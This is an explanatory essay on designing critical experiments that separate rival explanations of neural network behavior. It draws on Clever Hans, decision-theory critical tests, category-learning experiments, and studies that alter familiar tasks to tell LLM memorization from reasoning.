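# Designing behavioral tests that tell rival explanations of a neural network's behavior apart

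## What a critical test is and what it can show

A critical test is an experiment in which rival explanations of a behavior predict clearly different outcomes, so the result counts against at least one of them. Researchers need such tests because a neural network can reach the same correct answer in several ways, and a high score does not show which one it used. Psychologists faced this problem long before neural networks existed, and their best-known case is the horse Clever Hans.

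Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s who answered questions about sums, dates and spelling by tapping a hoof. His owner, a mathematics teacher named Wilhelm von Osten, asked the questions. A commission of experts examined Hans in 1904 and found no trickery. In *Clever Hans* (1911), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst described a test that varied whether the person asking knew the answer. This should make no difference if Hans could calculate, but if he took cues from that person, he should fail whenever the person did not know.

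For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right. Pfungst repeated each problem immediately with the answer known to the questioners, and Hans got 29 of 31 right. With written numerals, Hans was right in 8% of 49 tests when the questioner did not know the number and in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner did. Pfungst alternated the two conditions, so fatigue could not explain the failures. He put the overall success rate at 90 to 100% when the questioner knew the answer and at most 10% otherwise. Two small series exceeded that 10%. Hans got 2 of 10 right in a memory test and 4 of 14 on calendar dates, where his keeper was standing by and knew the four answers Hans got right.

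This ruled out arithmetic without showing what Hans was doing instead. Pfungst next fitted large blinders. Hans answered 89% of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 6% of 35 when he could not. Pfungst noticed that questioners bent forward slightly after asking and jerked their heads up when the tapping reached the number they expected. He then deliberately gave this signal at the wrong time. When he asked Hans to add 3 and 4 and stayed bent over until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six tests of this kind gave similar results. Arithmetic predicts 7 and cue-reading predicts 14, so this wrong answer is much more informative than correct answers on ordinary trials, which both explanations predict.

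Neural networks can succeed in the same way. Lapuschkin and colleagues reported in 2019 that an image classifier identified horses almost perfectly because many of the horse pictures carried a copyright tag. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares this case to Hans.

### The terms

Both explanations of Hans were claims about a procedure. A *mechanistic hypothesis* is the same kind of claim about a network. It describes how the network turns an input into an output, not only which outputs it gives. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) makes this point using a distinction from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. Two systems are weakly equivalent when they compute the same input–output function, and strongly equivalent when they also use the same algorithm and functional architecture. A program that looks up products in a table and a program that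 does long multiplication give the same answers for every product in the table. If the table covered every possible input, no test of the answers alone could tell the programs apart. Critical tests are possible because real rival hypotheses usually predict the same outputs over only a limited range of inputs, and the experimenter can look for an input outside that range.

A *manipulation* is a deliberate change to the prompt, task, training data or network, made to see how behavior changes. Pfungst, for example, kept the answer from the questioner. An *auxiliary assumption* is a claim outside the hypothesis that must be true for the hypothesis to yield its prediction, such as that the model understood the instructions. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026), which weighs rival accounts of reasoning in language models, adds that designers must state before the experiment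 runs which outcome would favor one hypothesis and count against a competitor.

*Memorization* means producing an output stored from particular training examples. *Generalization* means producing an output by a rule or procedure that also works on inputs unlike the training examples. The two can be hard to tell apart. A common test for memorization is to give a language model the opening of a training passage and check whether it assigns a high probability to the exact continuation. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, object that a model may complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" simply because that name is a common placeholder. Under a stricter definition, *counterfactual memorization*, a passage counts as memorized only if models trained without it perform much worse on it than models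 trained with it.

That comparison requires retraining for every passage. Tiwari and colleagues therefore proposed a check that takes less computation. It divides the probability of the continuation after its own opening by its average probability after other openings drawn from the training data. A ratio near 1 means that the continuation is likely after almost any opening. By this standard, 55 to 90% of the sequences that the usual measure would label as memorized looked predictable rather than memorized. They compared their check with counterfactual memorization on only 50 passages (the correlation was 0.71), so the exact share is uncertain. Whatever the share, verbatim output is weak evidence of storage when the words are predictable anyway.

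*Retrieval* means answering by recalling a stored fact or solution, and *reasoning* means deriving an answer through intermediate steps that depend on the question as posed. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a retrieval question from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, which asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. Someone who has never seen the term "appeal to ignorance" can hardly derive it. The paper sets a demanding standard for reasoning, requiring that both the choice of the next step and the decision to stop depend on what the earlier steps produced.

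They also describe a middle case, which they call comprehension, in which learned associations are enough to answer a question. When asked where Sammy might go if he wants to be where the people are, a model can pick "populated areas" because the words are associated. A test that rules out word-for-word recall does not rule this out. The same question can also test reasoning in one network and not in another, depending on what each has seen. A model that has seen three school mathematics problems may have to work out the fourth, while a model that has seen 10,000 may complete the next one as a familiar pattern.

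These labels don't exclude one another. A network that reasons about chemistry still has to retrieve facts about chemistry. Memorization and generalization can even share internal components. *Reason to Rote* (2025) studied language models that had memorized noisy training examples and found that the components behind generalization appeared to be a subset of those behind memorization. "The model reasons" is therefore too broad to test, and a useful hypothesis concerns a particular kind of answer to a particular kind of question.

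### A worked example: two urns

In *Testing theories of risky decision making via critical tests*, a paper on how people choose between gambles, Birnbaum (2011) defines a critical property as a theorem of one theory that a rival theory violates. His main example uses two urns, each holding 100 tickets. A player picks an urn, draws one ticket at random and wins the amount on it.

- Urn A: 85 tickets for $96, 5 tickets for $90 and 10 tickets for $12.
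- Urn B: 90 tickets for $96, 5 tickets for $14 and 5 tickets for $12.

Urn B is the better gamble. For every amount, the chance of winning at least that much is as high in B as in A, and for some amounts it is higher. Economists call this stochastic dominance.

| Chance of winning at least | Urn A | Urn B |
|---|---|---|
| $12 | 100% | 100% |
| $14 | 90% | 95% |
| $90 | 90% | 90% |
| $96 | 85% | 90% |

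Cumulative prospect theory, an influential account of risky choice by Tversky and Kahneman, implies that people will choose B. The theory has two adjustable parts. A function u gives the subjective value of each prize, and a function W turns the chance of winning at least a given amount into a decision weight. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, give the general formula, and for these urns it reduces to:

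value of B − value of A = [W(0.95) − W(0.90)] × [u(14) − u(12)] + [W(0.90) − W(0.85)] × [u(96) − u(90)]

Every bracket is positive as long as people prefer more money to less and give a higher chance more weight than a lower one. The exact shapes of u and W don't otherwise matter, so no parameter setting lets the theory predict A.

A rival theory, the transfer of attention exchange model, can predict a preference for A. It calculates the value of a gamble as a weighted average of its prizes, and a prize on only five tickets gets more weight than its probability warrants. This raises the value of A, where the five tickets pay $90, and lowers the value of B, where they pay $14. With the parameter values that Birnbaum and Bahra list for predicting new experiments, the calculated values are about $63 for A and $46 for B, although the average payoffs are $87.30 and $87.70.

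Researchers have given choices like this to thousands of people. About 60 to 70% of undergraduates chose A. Carelessness cannot easily explain a majority, because people who truly preferred B would have to choose wrongly more than half the time. When Birnbaum corrects for response noise, the estimated rate of true violations is even higher.

A critical test gives stronger evidence than a comparison of fit, in which a researcher tunes each theory's parameters and prefers the theory that comes closest to the data. Which theory fits best depends on the problems chosen, how the parameters are estimated and how fit is measured, and a wrong theory can fit better than the one that generated the data. Birnbaum's example is the priority heuristic, a rule in which people compare the worst outcomes first and consider other features only if those outcomes are too close. Its proponents favored it because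 it predicted the majority choice in existing data more often than its rivals did. On 60 new problems that researchers devised to test its predictions, it predicted the majority choice in 18, while random guessing would average 30.

A critical property can also link two choices. The priority heuristic belongs to a family of rules that consider one feature at a time and ignore any feature on which the options are equal. Suppose one urn pays $100 or $5 and another pays $50 or $20, with the same chance of the larger prize in both. Under any rule in this family, changing that shared chance should not make anyone switch urns. When Birnbaum lowered it from 90% to 10%, an estimated 63% of people switched from the first urn to the second. Tests of neural networks often take this form, using the change in a network's answers between two versions of a task as evidence.

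### How much a result counts

Hypotheses about neural networks seldom have theorems. "The model memorized these questions" makes some results likely and others unlikely, and forbids almost nothing. The natural measure is then the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the result if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the other is true:

P(result given H1) / P(result given H2)

A likelihood ratio near 1 means the result hardly separates the two explanations. Multiplying the ratio by the odds on H1 before the test gives the odds on H1 after it.

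Let H1 be the hypothesis that a model reasons through a set of arithmetic word problems, and H2 the hypothesis that it memorized the answers from its training data. A researcher first gives the model the original problems, then gives it versions with the numbers changed so that the original answers are wrong. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Result | P if it reasons | P if it memorized | Ratio | Chance that it reasons, starting from 50% |
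|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% on the original problems | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 49% |
| At least 80% on the changed problems | 0.85 | 0.02 | 42.5 | 98% |
| Below 80% on the changed problems | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.15 | 13% |

The high score on the original problems lowers the estimated probability that the model is reasoning by about one percentage point. Adding more questions of the same kind would not help much, since both hypotheses predict success on them.

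The ratio has a weakness that *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014) illustrates with a deck of cards. Someone draws the ace of diamonds from a shuffled deck. The hypothesis that all 52 cards are aces of diamonds gives this result a probability of 1, and the hypothesis of a normal deck gives it 1/52, so the ratio favors the trick deck by 52 to 1. Whatever card came up, the ratio would favor a deck made up entirely of that card by the same amount. The statistician Richard Royall accepts this consequence, but says the evidence, though strong, is not strong enough to overcome a reasonable person's prior belief that the deck is normal. That answer is coherent, but it helps little with a new model, because nobody has firm prior beliefs about how the model works. The ratio will always favor an explanation tailored to the data over one whose predictions could have been wrong. The remedy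 is to write down the hypotheses and their predictions before running the test.

### What a result leaves open

A failed prediction does not by itself refute a hypothesis, because the prediction also depends on other assumptions, any of which could be wrong. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this argument in *Physical Theory and Experiment* (1954, in English translation), using Foucault's measurement of the speed of light as his example. Newton's theory that light consists of particles implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and Foucault found that it travels more slowly. Duhem concluded that Newton's system of optics was wrong, but the particle hypothesis itself might have survived with different assumptions about how matter acts on the particles.

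Blaming an auxiliary assumption is sometimes correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes one case where this worked and one where it failed. When Uranus departed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's mechanics, gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, and found Neptune in 1846. They also proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain why Mercury departed from its predicted orbit, but Vulcan does not exist, and the anomaly went unexplained until Einstein's general relativity.

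We can calculate how much a doubtful assumption weakens a behavioral test. In the example above, a score below 80% on the changed problems lowers the probability that the model reasons from 50% to 13%. If there is a 20% chance that the model misread the changed problems and would have failed whatever its method, the probability that a reasoning model fails rises from 15% to 32%, and the same score lowers the probability of reasoning only to about 25%.

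Duhem's point is less discouraging here than in physics, because an experimenter can often check the assumptions separately. Pfungst had to assume that the blinders blocked Hans's view and that wearing them did not upset the horse. Hans got 89% of tests right when he wore them but could still see the questioner, which settled the second assumption. The first assumption had been unreliable with an earlier pair, which was too small. In 39 of 108 tests, nobody could tell whether Hans had peered around the edge, and he got 72% of those right. Counting them as tests without sight would have put his success rate in that condition above 50%, and Pfungst notes that several observers made this mistake.

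Passing a test does not prove a hypothesis, because the prediction may have come true for some other reason. Eliminating a rival does not prove it either, unless the two are the only possibilities. Duhem observes that physicists once took light to be either particles or waves in a mechanical medium, until Maxwell showed that it could equally be an electrical disturbance. Pfungst's first experiment showed that Hans could not add, but the horse might still have been responding to sounds, smells or, as one newspaper correspondent believed, thought waves from his master's brain. Birnbaum holds that a passed test means only that a theory can be retained, but adds that confidence in it can reasonably grow as it passes more tests that it might have failed. Solving the changed word problems is one such test. If a model passes, word-for-word recall is a poor explanation of its answers, but a familiar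 pattern that it learned from thousands of similar problems could still produce them.

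## Turning explanations into predictions

"The model memorized it" can describe several procedures, and they predict different behavior on the same question. A network might repeat a stored passage, reuse the answer to a similar question, put new values into a stored template, or combine many narrow rules of thumb. Anyone planning a critical test has to specify which procedure they mean, then work out what it predicts for particular inputs.

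### What "it memorized" can mean

Even word-for-word reproduction has more than one cause. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) examined training passages that the Pythia language models reproduce exactly, meaning that a model given the first 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) generates the correct next 32. The paper sorted these passages into three groups. A model *recites* text that occurs at least six times in its training data, such as a software license. It *reconstructs* text that follows a predictable pattern, such as "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3". It *recollects* the remaining passages. Most passages were recited in every model, but the recollected share grew from 4.49% in the smallest model to 11.34% in the largest.

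A model that has learned a pattern can reproduce a sequence it has never seen. If a researcher invents a new sequence with the same pattern, such a model can complete it as well as it completed the original, but a model that only stored the original passage can't. The recollected share probably overstates how much rare text the models had stored, because Prashanth and colleagues checked only for repetition and upward counting, and much of the recollected computer code followed other patterns.

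A list of rival explanations can easily leave out narrow rules of thumb. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, asked whether language models do arithmetic with a robust algorithm or from memory, and concluded that they do neither. They gave Llama3-8B and three other models short problems such as "226 − 68 =" and traced which internal units affected the answer. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers, roughly 1.5% of the neurons in each layer, were enough to produce correct answers. Many of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. One is active for subtraction problems whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the probability of numbers in that range. Several neurons each slightly raise the probability of 158, and together they make it the most likely answer, although no single neuron computes it. The researchers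 matched 91% of the most important neurons to patterns of this kind and called the mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

To see how the predictions differ, suppose a model's training data contain this problem: "Ana has 14 apples and gives 5 to Ben. How many does she have left?" The answer is 9. A researcher could test the model with four items:

- **Repeated:** the same problem. The answer is 9.
- **Reworded:** "Ben gets 5 of Ana's 14 apples. How many does Ana keep?" The answer is 9.
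- **Altered:** "Ana has 17 apples and gets 5 from Ben. How many does she have now?" The answer is 22.
- **Wholly new:** "A tram carries 31 people. At one stop 8 get off, and at the next 6 get on. How many are aboard?" The answer is 29.

| Hypothesis | Repeated | Reworded | Altered | Wholly new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim recall | 9 | A guess, unless enough of the wording survives to trigger recall | 9 or a guess | A guess |
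| Similarity to stored examples | 9 | 9 | 9, or the answer to another similar problem | 29 only if similar stored problems have that answer |
| Template with new values | 9 | 9 if the template still fits | 12 | Wrong unless another template fits |
| Collection of narrow heuristics | 9 | Usually 9 | 22 or a near miss | Right for some wordings and numbers, wrong for others |
| General procedure | 9 | 9 | 22 | 29 |

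Every hypothesis predicts 9 for the repeated problem. The altered problem is the most useful because the wrong answers differ. A model that recalls the old answer gives 9, and one that puts 17 into the old subtraction template gives 12.

The altered problem separates the three explanations only because it changes both the number 14 and the direction of the gift. If only the number had changed, to 17, the template and the general procedure would both give 12. If only the direction had changed, the template and verbatim recall would both give 9.

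A single problem can't show whether the model uses the heuristics or a general procedure, since both can produce 22. Telling them apart requires predicting where each would make errors and testing many problems. Heuristics should fail on particular combinations of numbers or wording that they cover poorly, whereas a general procedure should fail mainly as problems get longer. Even if the model answers the altered problem correctly, it may still have recalled the answer to the original.

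The similarity hypothesis takes the most work to turn into a prediction, because nearly every question resembles something in a large training set. The hypothesis can accommodate any answer unless the researcher says in advance what counts as similar and how quickly a stored example's influence fades as the resemblance weakens. Psychologists specified both in the 1970s, in a dispute about how people learn categories.

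### Prototypes and stored examples

According to prototype theory, people who learn a category form a summary of its typical features and compare new items to that summary. People classify a prototype they have never seen about as well as the items they trained on, which seemed to be strong evidence for the theory.

Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, pointed out that a theory without prototypes predicts the same thing. In this kind of theory, called an *exemplar* model, people store only the individual examples and classify a new item by its similarity to them. The prototype resembles many stored examples of its own category and few of the other, so people should classify it well. The finding therefore could not separate exemplar models from prototype theory.

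Medin and Schaffer therefore looked for items on which the theories disagree. In their first experiment, prototype theory predicted no difference between certain pairs of items, while the exemplar model predicted one. They saw two weaknesses in this test. First, supporting prototype theory would have required showing that there was no difference, which is hard to do. Second, no way of adding up the features could sort the training items correctly, so the test may have been unfair to prototype theory.

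Their second experiment fixed both problems with a set of items now known as the 5–4 categories. Each item has four features, each with two possible values, written 1 and 0. If the items are geometric shapes, the first digit might stand for color, the second for form, the third for size and the fourth for the number of shapes.

- **Category A:** 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101, 0111
- **Category B:** 1100, 0110, 0001, 0000

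The prototype of A is 1111, the most common value of each feature, and participants do not see it during training. The prototype of B is 0000, although the members of B are evenly split on the second feature. The critical comparison is between 1110 and 1010, which both belong to A.

Prototype theory predicts that 1110 is easier. Let w₁ to w₄ be the weights a person gives the four features. Each 1 counts as evidence for A and each 0 as evidence against it:

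evidence for A from 1110 = w₁ + w₂ + w₃ − w₄

evidence for A from 1010 = w₁ − w₂ + w₃ − w₄

The difference is 2w₂, which is negative only if the person counts the second feature as evidence for the wrong category. No other choice of weights makes 1010 easier. Medin and Schaffer showed that this holds for any model that adds up the evidence from separate features. A fixed bonus for items the person remembers from training would not change the order, because both items would receive it.

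The exemplar model multiplies instead of adding. Two identical items have a similarity of 1, and each mismatched feature multiplies the similarity by a number s between 0 and 1, so one mismatch gives s and two give s². The full model allows a different s for each feature. The probability of answering A is the total similarity to the stored A items divided by the total similarity to all nine stored items.

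| Stored item | Category | Similarity to 1110 | Similarity to 1010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1110 | A | 1 | s |
| 1010 | A | s | 1 |
| 1011 | A | s² | s |
| 1101 | A | s² | s³ |
| 0111 | A | s² | s³ |
| 1100 | B | s | s² |
| 0110 | B | s | s² |
| 0001 | B | s⁴ | s³ |
| 0000 | B | s³ | s² |

With s = 0.3, the sums are:

1110: A total = 1 + s + 3s² = 1.570; B total = 2s + s³ + s⁴ = 0.635; probability of A = 1.570 / 2.205 = 0.71

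1010: A total = 1 + 2s + 2s³ = 1.654; B total = 3s² + s³ = 0.297; probability of A = 1.654 / 1.951 = 0.85

The order reverses because close neighbors matter far more than distant ones. Item 1110 is one feature away from two B items and only one other A item, while item 1010 is one feature away from two other A items and no B items.

This prediction is less secure than the one from prototype theory. If s is the same for every feature, 1010 is easier only when s is below about 0.83. Above that value, the model barely distinguishes the categories, and 1110 becomes slightly easier. Medin and Schaffer acknowledged that their prediction was not completely parameter-free, but said that it held over a large range of values. An advantage for 1010 would therefore be strong evidence against prototype theory, while an advantage for 1110 would be weaker evidence against the exemplar model, because a value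 of s above about 0.83 could still produce a slight one.

Success on a new item does not rule out reliance on stored examples. With s = 0.3, the exemplar model gives a probability of 0.86 for 1111, which is not in memory, higher than for the stored item 1110.

### What people did

Thirty-two people learned to sort nine cards showing geometric shapes. They saw each card, chose A or B, and found out whether they were right. They went through the set until they made no errors, up to a maximum of 16 times. The table gives the average number of errors on each card, the number of features the card shares with its own prototype, and the exemplar model's probability of a correct answer at s = 0.3.

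| Item | Category | Features shared with prototype | Exemplar model | Mean errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | B | 4 | 0.88 | 3.1 |
| 1011 | A | 3 | 0.90 | 3.2 |
| **1010** | A | 2 | 0.85 | **3.3** |
| 0001 | B | 3 | 0.82 | 3.9 |
| 0111 | A | 3 | 0.74 | 4.5 |
| 1101 | A | 3 | 0.74 | 4.8 |
| **1110** | A | 3 | 0.71 | **4.9** |
| 0110 | B | 2 | 0.62 | 5.2 |
| 1100 | B | 2 | 0.62 | 5.5 |

People made more errors on 1110 (4.9) than on 1010 (3.3), as the exemplar model predicts. The exemplar model also ranks the other items in nearly the right order. When Medin and Schaffer fitted both models to the errors, the correlation between predicted and observed ranks was 0.99 for the exemplar model and 0.81 for the model that adds up features.

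The rest of the evidence was weaker. In a third experiment, with schematic faces, people made 5.5 errors on 1110 and 4.2 on 1010. This difference was statistically significant only among the 14 of 32 people who learned the task. On the tests after learning, which included new items, the two kinds of model fitted about equally well. The evidence against prototype theory therefore came mainly from errors during learning.

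### The hypothesis missing from the design

The 5–4 categories became a standard way to study category learning, and results from them helped shift opinion toward exemplar models. In *Prototypes in the Mist*, Smith and Minda (1998) suspected that the design favored exemplar models. When a few items keep repeating and the categories have little structure, people may stop looking for categories and memorize each item's label. Smith and Minda found that, with larger and more distinct categories, the prototype model fitted better early in learning and lost its advantage only slowly.

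*Thirty Categorization Results in Search of a Model* (2000) reanalyzed 30 data sets from the 5–4 categories and concluded that the exemplar model fitted better only because it reproduced people's advantage on the items they had trained on. Other models fitted equally well once they could do the same, such as a prototype model with an added memory for individual training items.

Nosofsky (2000) objected in *Exemplar representation without generalization?* that many of the 30 data sets came from experiments that changed the task too much to test the 5–4 structure. He also found it implausible that people either remember an item completely or get no help from it, as the revised prototype models assumed.

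Fitting more models did not settle the dispute. Vanpaemel, Pattyn and Storms compared 780 models on the same data in *Yet Another Look at Thirty Categorization Results*. Each model divides the items of a category into groups and stores the average of each group. The prototype model keeps the whole category as one group, while the exemplar model puts each item in its own group. The exemplar model had the best average rank, but it was the best in only two data sets, and the prototype model was never the best. When people had to answer quickly, the prototype model came second and the exemplar model 81st, so the procedure people use may depend on the conditions. None of the 780 models combined a prototype with a separate memory for training items, which was the possibility in dispute.

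In 2003, two psychologists at Arizona State University measured memorization more directly. They reasoned that if people use the structure of a category, they should learn to sort its items faster than they could memorize them one by one. One group learned to sort nine items into two categories, while another learned a different response, from 1 to 9, for each item. The second task had no categories to use, so it measured how quickly people could memorize the items.

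The two scores are not directly comparable, because guessing works better with two possible answers than with nine. Suppose someone has memorized m of the nine items. In the identification task, they will guess about one more correctly by using the responses that are left. In the category task, they will guess half of the rest. The expected scores are:

identification = (m + 1) / 9

categorization = [m + (9 − m) / 2] / 9

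Someone who has memorized five items should score 67% on identification and 78% on categorization. Combining the formulas gives the categorization score to expect from memorization alone:

expected categorization = 4/9 + identification / 2

The *category advantage* is the actual categorization score minus this expected score, averaged over the rounds of training in which neither group scored perfectly.

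The psychologists first checked the measure on cases where they knew the answer. Only memorization can work for unrelated pictures, such as a suitcase, a cactus and a moon, assigned to two categories at random, and the category advantage there was 0.001. It was 0.145 for irregular polygons made by distorting two basic shapes. Earlier work had shown that people can learn such polygon categories even when no polygon repeats, which memorization cannot explain.

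The psychologists then tested the 5–4 categories with geometric shapes. The advantage was 0.016, which was not statistically significant, compared with 0.276 when a single feature determined the category. In a larger experiment with drawings of bugs, the corresponding figures were −0.002 and 0.24. The psychologists concluded that most people had memorized the nine items, although about a fifth showed signs of using a simple rule with exceptions.

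The bug experiment also cast doubt on using errors on individual items as evidence. Errors on each item in the identification task, which had no categories, accounted for 63% of the variation in errors across items in the category task. This suggests another explanation for the difference between 1110 and 1010. Three other items in the set differ from 1110 by one feature, but only two differ from 1010 by one. If similar items are harder to memorize separately, someone who memorizes each item without any help from the categories would also find 1110 harder, which is the result that seemed to support the exemplar model.

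Supporters of the exemplar model regard memorizing items and classifying them as the same process, so they don't count evidence of memorization against the model. Others think people have a separate system for learning categories, which the 5–4 task would barely test.

Later experiments suggest that people did more than learn nine separate labels. *Instance memorization and category influence* (Johansen, Fouquet and colleagues, 2013) compared the standard 5–4 categories with a version that had even less structure. In a second experiment, people studied a display of all nine items for five minutes to memorize them. In both experiments, the categories influenced how easily people learned individual items and how they classified new ones. Johansen and colleagues argued that this contradicts theories in which each remembered item can affect the classification of another only on its own, without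 people generalizing across several items.

This can be consistent with a category advantage near zero. That measure averages over all nine items, and similar items can help when they share a category and hurt when they do not, so the effects could cancel in the average but still be visible in individual items. The dispute has since moved to training items that never repeat. In 2019, Homa and colleagues reported results that they considered a severe challenge to exemplar models. Hu and Nosofsky (2022) defended the exemplar model in *Exemplar-Model Account of Categorization and Recognition When Training Instances Never Repeat*.

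The two theories predicted opposite results for the 5–4 categories, and the errors in learning counted against the simple prototype model. But those errors did not establish the exemplar model's account of how people generalize, because memorization could produce the same pattern and was not among the hypotheses compared. Comparing predictions in advance, or simulating data from each hypothesis to check that the analysis can tell them apart (*model recovery*), would not have exposed the problem unless someone had thought to include memorization. A researcher can look for missing hypotheses by asking how the simplest learner could produce the expected result, then adding a condition in which only that strategy works.

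For a neural network, that condition can be a task with no pattern to learn. *Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023) describes such a task for a small network with about 701,000 adjustable parameters. The main tasks were binary addition and multiplication. For each, the researchers generated all 16,384 possible problems, trained the network on three quarters of them and kept the rest for testing. In the control task, the outputs had no relation to the inputs, so the network could learn the training set only by memorizing it.

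The speed at which a network learns such a control gives a baseline for memorization, much as the identification task did for people. If the network learns real addition no faster than arbitrary pairs, it may be memorizing both. If it learns addition much faster, it is using some regularity in the problems, but it could be doing so through similarity between examples, a set of heuristics or a general procedure. Distinguishing rule use from similarity to stored examples requires training data that fit both explanations, followed by test items for which they predict different answers.

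## Altering familiar tasks so that recall gives a wrong answer

Researchers seldom control a large language model's training data, but they can take a task the model has almost certainly seen and alter it so that recalling the answer and working it out give different results. In one well-known riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The solution is that Friday is his horse. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) changes the day he leaves to Monday, so that counting the days is enough. A model that recalls the original riddle may still mention the horse.

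An *answer-changing edit* alters a detail of a familiar task so that the old answer becomes wrong. A *meaning-preserving edit* rewords the task or replaces details such as names, but keeps the correct answer the same. Recall and reasoning produce different patterns of results across the two kinds of edit.

| Edit | If the model recalls | If the model reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning-preserving | Accuracy falls, if the new wording no longer triggers the memory | Accuracy stays the same |
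| Answer-changing | It gives the old answer | It gives the new answer |

The top row gives the weaker test, because a model may recognize a reworded task and still answer from recall. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) compared classic probability puzzles with disguised versions. Performance fell by more than 20% on average, but stronger models sometimes still named the original puzzle.

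Accuracy can also fall for more than one reason after an edit that preserves meaning. In *Beyond Math*, Jiang and Ferraro (2024) replaced the names of characters in scenes from television, films and novels, turning Sheldon into Jie Zhang, for example. People's accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points, so the questions remained answerable. The accuracy of GPT-4o and two other models fell by up to 45.2%, which Jiang and Ferraro attribute to lost verbatim recall. But a famous name also gives a model useful background about the character. Jiang and Ferraro supplied short character descriptions to make up for this, but these may not replace everything the model had learned.

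### Why the old answer tells more than the score

An altered task may be harder than the original, and then a model that reasons will also do worse on it. For *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Huang, Guo and colleagues had twelve doctoral students rewrite 279 difficult competition problems in two ways. Both edits change the answer, but the original method of solution still works after the simple edit and fails after the hard one.

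| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit | Errors on hard edits that gave the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94% | 95% | 78% | 9 of 60 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92% | 91% | 78% | 10 of 61 |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 62% | 39% | 14 of 169 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65% | 58% | 39% | 13 of 171 |

All four models lost at least 14 percentage points on the hard edits. Both hypotheses predict this drop, because the students wrote those problems to require more advanced mathematics. The last column is more informative, because an algebra mistake can produce almost any wrong number and will seldom produce the answer to the original problem.

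When a model gives the original problem's answer to an edited problem, the original probably influenced the response, but the model may have recalled an assumption about the question and not the answer itself. In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, three of them are picked at random to give a presentation, and the chance that the three sit together is 1/12. The edited problem has them present in a set order and asks for the chance that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third, which is 1/36. In one response, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ignored the order and worked out the answer to the original problem, 1/12. Huang and colleagues found only one pair of problems for which a model repeated its whole response word for word.

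The results also offer a way to separate familiarity from difficulty, because some of the source problems come from a public training set and others from the matching test set. Llama-3.1-8B solved 45% of the original training problems and 24% of the original test problems. After the simple edit, it solved 35% and 26%. Accuracy fell only on the training problems, whose originals the model had probably seen. If the edit had made the problems harder, accuracy should have fallen in both groups. MetaMath-13B, a specialized math model, fell from 32% to 7% on the training problems and rose from 5% to 8% on the test problems, which erased its advantage on the training set. o1-mini did not show this pattern.

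Accuracy can even rise after an edit. In *ReverseMath*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) swapped the answer to each problem with one of its numbers, so that the model is given the old answer and has to find the number it replaced. On problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, Gemma3-27B's accuracy rose from 16% to 44%, while DeepSeek-R1-32B's fell from 42% to 29%. Models sometimes returned the old answer, but that is weaker evidence of recall in this design, because the altered problem contains the old answer and the model could have copied it.

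### Changing the rules of a task

Many researchers who ran the first of these experiments were asking whether language models can reason at all. AI systems have since proved open mathematical conjectures, so the question now is which mechanism produced a particular behavior, and the older designs still help answer it.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 eleven tasks, each in its usual form and in a *counterfactual* form with different rules. One counterfactual task was addition in base 9, where "10" means nine, so 27 + 62 is 100 instead of the familiar 89. Others used chess with the knights and bishops swapped, and a version of Python that numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. If a model relies on habits specific to the usual rules, instead of a general procedure that carries over to new ones, it should do worse on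 the counterfactual form.

A model might fail because it did not understand the new rules. Wu and colleagues therefore added a *comprehension check* to each task, a much easier question that also depends on the changed rule. For base 9, they asked for the next number after a given one, such as 20 after 18. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did substantially worse on the counterfactual tasks. When asked for upside-down drawings, GPT-4 placed a test line correctly but sometimes still drew the house upright.

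Wu and colleagues acknowledged that scores could also have dropped because some counterfactual tasks are harder. Base 11 has an extra digit, and sums in base 9 are longer on average. (The same objection is central to a dispute over whether models can solve letter-string analogies.) But difficulty alone doesn't easily explain why the models did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, since base 16 needs six extra digits and base 11 needs only one. Bases 8 and 16 are common in computing, so the models had probably seen more of them. Most counterfactual scores were still above chance, and GPT-4's scores on the usual and counterfactual versions tended to rise and fall together. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist.

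*MatheMagic* (2025) later changed the rules of arithmetic, gave models examples of the new rules and directly counted how often they still gave the standard answer. Qwen2.5 32B partly adapted, but it gave the standard answer more often than chance would predict, and less capable models did so more often still. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 74.8% to 41.2% on problems with invented rules. That drop alone could reflect either recall of the usual rules or the difficulty of the new problems, although the model's written reasoning pointed to recall.

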